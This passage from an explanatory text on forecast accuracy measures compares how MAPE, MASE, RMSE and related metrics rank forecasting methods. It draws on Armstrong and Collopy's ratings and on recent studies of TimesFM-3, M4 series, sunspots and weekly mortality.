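|---|---|---|
| MAPE and RMSE | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| MAPE and median APE | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| MAPE and GMRAE | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| RMSE and GMRAE | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Median APE and GMRAE | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The measures agreed more closely with 90 series than with 18, so much of the disagreement at 18 was noise. Adding series would not have reduced disagreement caused by differences in what they measure. Some disagreement remained at 90 series, especially between Percent Better, which ignores the size of the errors, and the other measures. The correlation between Percent Better and MAPE was only 0.35.

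Armstrong and Collopy rated each measure on five criteria, using the data for reliability and validity and their own judgment for the other three. Validity here means that a measure's ranking of methods resembles the rankings from the other measures, and sensitivity means that the score responds to changes in a model.

| Measure | Reliability | Validity | Resistance to outliers | Sensitivity | Use for decisions |
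|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good | Good |
| MAPE | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Median APE | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| GMRAE | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Median relative error | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Percent Better | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |

Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recommend different measures for different tasks because no measure does well on every criterion. For tuning a model, they recommend the geometric mean relative absolute error (GMRAE). For choosing between methods, they recommend the median relative absolute error when there are few series and the median APE when there are many. They advise against RMSE for comparisons across series, and against MAPE where large errors are likely, because it favours low forecasts.

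MAPE's rankings had the highest average correlation with a consensus of all six measures, so the case against MAPE did not come from its rankings. The correlation was 0.90 for MAPE, 0.89 for GMRAE and 0.62 for RMSE. Each measure is part of the consensus, which raises all these figures. The comparison did not include RMSPE, which was mentioned only as another candidate.

### A simulation with known processes

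Simulated data make it easier to find out why two measures disagree. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with 200 series per process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations). They forecast the next 12 values of each series with TimesFM-3, a pretrained model that Google released in August 2026, and with five classical methods. The classical methods were the seasonal naive forecast, the Theta method (which won the M3 competition), AutoETS and AutoARIMA (which automatically select an exponential smoothing or ARIMA model), and the average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA.

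For a process whose yearly pattern slowly changes, the seasonal naive forecast has the lowest MAPE (2.360%), ahead of TimesFM-3 (2.801%), but AutoARIMA has the lowest MASE at every length from 48 observations on. Ebrahim and colleagues attribute this difference in ranking to MAPE's asymmetry between forecasts that are too high and too low.

Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation. They give one MAPE for the whole process, which includes the series with only 24 observations, but AutoARIMA's lead on MASE begins at 48. Averaging the MASE over all four lengths removes the difference:

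| Method | MAPE | MASE, 24 observations | MASE, 48 | MASE, 96 | MASE, 200 | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.36% | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.80% | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.86% | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.27 |
| Average of three methods | 4.54% | 3.08 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| AutoETS | 4.99% | 3.60 | 1.72 | 2.41 | 1.09 | 2.20 |
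| Theta | 7.47% | 4.15 | 1.94 | 2.91 | 4.16 | 3.29 |

MAPE and the average MASE rank all six methods in the same order. AutoARIMA comes third because of the 200 series with only 24 monthly observations, which cover just two years. It chose a model without a seasonal pattern for all of them. When those series are excluded, its average MASE is 0.93 and it comes first.

The asymmetry is also too weak to explain much here. The series have a level of about 100, and the leading methods typically have errors of around 3%. If the forecast is 100, an actual value of 97 gives an error of 3.1% and 103 gives 2.9%. A separate MAPE for each length would settle the question.

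With the same averaging, MASE gives the same winner as MAPE on six of the other seven processes where MAPE exists. The exception is a process with a trend, where TimesFM-3 wins on MAPE and the average of three methods wins on MASE. These two forecasts score within 2% of each other on both measures.

The ninth process is intermittent, with demand in only 30% of periods. Every series contains a zero, so MAPE is undefined for all of them. The remaining measures produce three different winners, as these scores for series with 48 observations show:

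| Method | MASE | RMSSE | Symmetric MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | **0.708** | 0.774 | 196.2% |
| AutoARIMA | 0.962 | **0.718** | 170.6% |
| Average of three methods | 0.974 | 0.724 | 171.0% |
| Theta | 0.984 | 0.746 | 172.5% |
| AutoETS | 0.988 | 0.726 | 170.7% |
| Seasonal naive | 1.066 | 0.937 | **84.7%** |

TimesFM-3 comes first, fifth or last, depending on the measure. Its point forecast is the median of its predicted distribution, which minimises expected absolute error. On this process, that median is close to zero. Ebrahim and colleagues also tried the average of the model's nine predicted quantiles, which is closer to the mean. This left the predicted distribution unchanged but lowered the model's RMSSE to 0.717, level with AutoARIMA, and raised its MASE above 0.9.

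It ranks last on the symmetric MAPE because that measure assigns 200% to any positive forecast in a period without demand. The study counts a zero forecast in those periods as perfect, so always forecasting zero would score about 60% (200% in the 30% of periods with demand) and beat every method in the table. The all-zero forecast also had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at every length.

### Monthly and macroeconomic series

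Ebrahim and colleagues also scored 26 sets of forecasts for 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, which has no intermittent series. Ranking the forecasts by symmetric MAPE and by MASE gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.93. The same two competition entries come first and the same two naive benchmarks come last on both measures.

Rankings change mainly in the middle, where scores are close. One entry is 8th by symmetric MAPE and 15th by MASE, but on either measure the methods in 8th to 15th place are within 2% of one another. The choice of measure can still decide a comparison that people care about. TimesFM-3 beats its predecessor, TimesFM-2.5, on symmetric MAPE (8.05% against 8.15%) but loses to it on MASE (0.929 against 0.922).

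Switching from a mean to a median can change the ranking more than switching measures. On 101 monthly macroeconomic series, TimesFM-2.5 ranked ninth of ten methods by mean MASE but first by median MASE. TimesFM-3 rose from eighth to fourth. Ebrahim and colleagues explain that a few series raised its mean because it extended a recent movement much too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates.

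### Sunspots

de Carvalho, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-classical hybrid models based on error correction for time series forecasting*, compared three approaches on seven well-known series. The first uses a quantum model, then a classical neural network that predicts and corrects its errors. The others use a single classical network, or one classical network to correct another. The study used at most 150 values of each series and kept the last quarter for testing, which leaves about 37 years of sunspot numbers.

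| Approach, sunspot series | MSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum model with classical correction | 0.0109 | 0.0768 | **59.0%** |
| Single classical model | 0.0105 | 0.0885 | 110.8% |
| Classical model with classical correction | **0.0044** | **0.0650** | 62.0% |

In forecasts of sunspot numbers, the quantum hybrid ranks last by mean squared error (MSE), second by MAE and first by MAPE. Sunspot numbers rise and fall in cycles of about 11 years. MAPE magnifies errors in the troughs, where values are low, and the hybrid forecast the troughs best. The hybrid led by MSE until the last trough of the test period, after which its errors grew enough to put it last.

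The ranking by MAPE is hard to defend as an overall verdict, because the classical pair had 60% less squared error, and de Carvalho and colleagues agree that its forecasts followed the series better overall.

On the other six series, all three measures rank the three approaches in the same order. On each of these six, the winner's MAPE was more than 40% below the runner-up's. Because the measures pick different winners on the remaining series, the hybrid beats the classical pair on five of the seven series by MAPE but on only four by MSE or MAE.

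The study computed these scores after rescaling each series to run from 0 to 1. For series such as air temperature and the level of Lake Erie, the percentages therefore depend on an artificial zero, and only the rankings mean much.

### Weekly deaths in 30 countries

MAPE and MASE agree closely in *Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data*, which uses both to score three models of weekly death rates. The Li–Lee model combines a trend common to all countries with a separate trend for each country. The boosted model repeatedly fits the Li–Lee model to its own remaining errors. The Hyndman–Booth–Yasmeen model is a more elaborate alternative.

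| Model | MAPE, first month | MAPE, first 12 months | MASE, first month | MASE, first 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted | 5.28% | 5.91% | 0.616 | 0.706 |
| Li–Lee | 5.44% | 6.09% | 0.640 | 0.729 |
| Hyndman–Booth–Yasmeen | 5.99% | 6.73% | 0.732 | 0.831 |

The order is the same at all 12 horizons, even though the boosted model's lead over Li–Lee is only about 3% by MAPE and 3% to 4% by MASE. The 12-month scores are averages over 62,400 forecasts, so a small difference is less likely to depend on a few unusual values.

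The data also suit MAPE unusually well. The study left out countries with fewer than two million people because they often had weeks with no deaths, and it dropped ages 0 to 14 for the same reason. The agreement is therefore no evidence about small populations or children, where zero counts would have made MAPE undefined.

The best method differs by age group, although it does not change with the choice of measure. By MASE, the boosted model is best at every horizon for the three younger age groups, but the Li–Lee model is better for people aged 85 and over from the second month on.

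### When the choice matters

These studies show which conditions to check. They cover a few datasets that were not randomly selected, so they cannot show how often the winner changes across forecasting as a whole.

Zeros and near-zeros in the data are the clearest warning that the choice of measure may change which method wins. On the intermittent process, the winning method depended on the measure at every length. The sunspot troughs had a similar effect, though they did not make MAPE infinite.

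**Skewed outcomes** can make the winner depend on the measure when the methods forecast different quantities, such as the mean and the median. MAPE's bias toward low forecasts can also change the winner. This happened with the experts' changes to product forecasts in the previous section, which looked harmful by MAPE but helpful by most of the other measures.

Differences in scale between series mainly affect error measures expressed in the units of the data. In the M-competition, for example, five of the 1,001 series determined the RMSE ranking. Percentage and scaled errors avoid this problem, but they still weight small and large groups differently from a measure of total error. Under any of these measures, forecasting the total instead of its parts can reverse the ranking.

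The choice of measure can change which method wins when the scores are close. Methods separated by 1% or 2% switched places in the simulation and in the M4 data, while the 3% gap in the mortality study held at every horizon. Before attributing a reversal to the measure, an analyst should check that both scores cover the same series, lengths and horizons, since a mismatch in coverage was enough to move AutoARIMA from first place to third.
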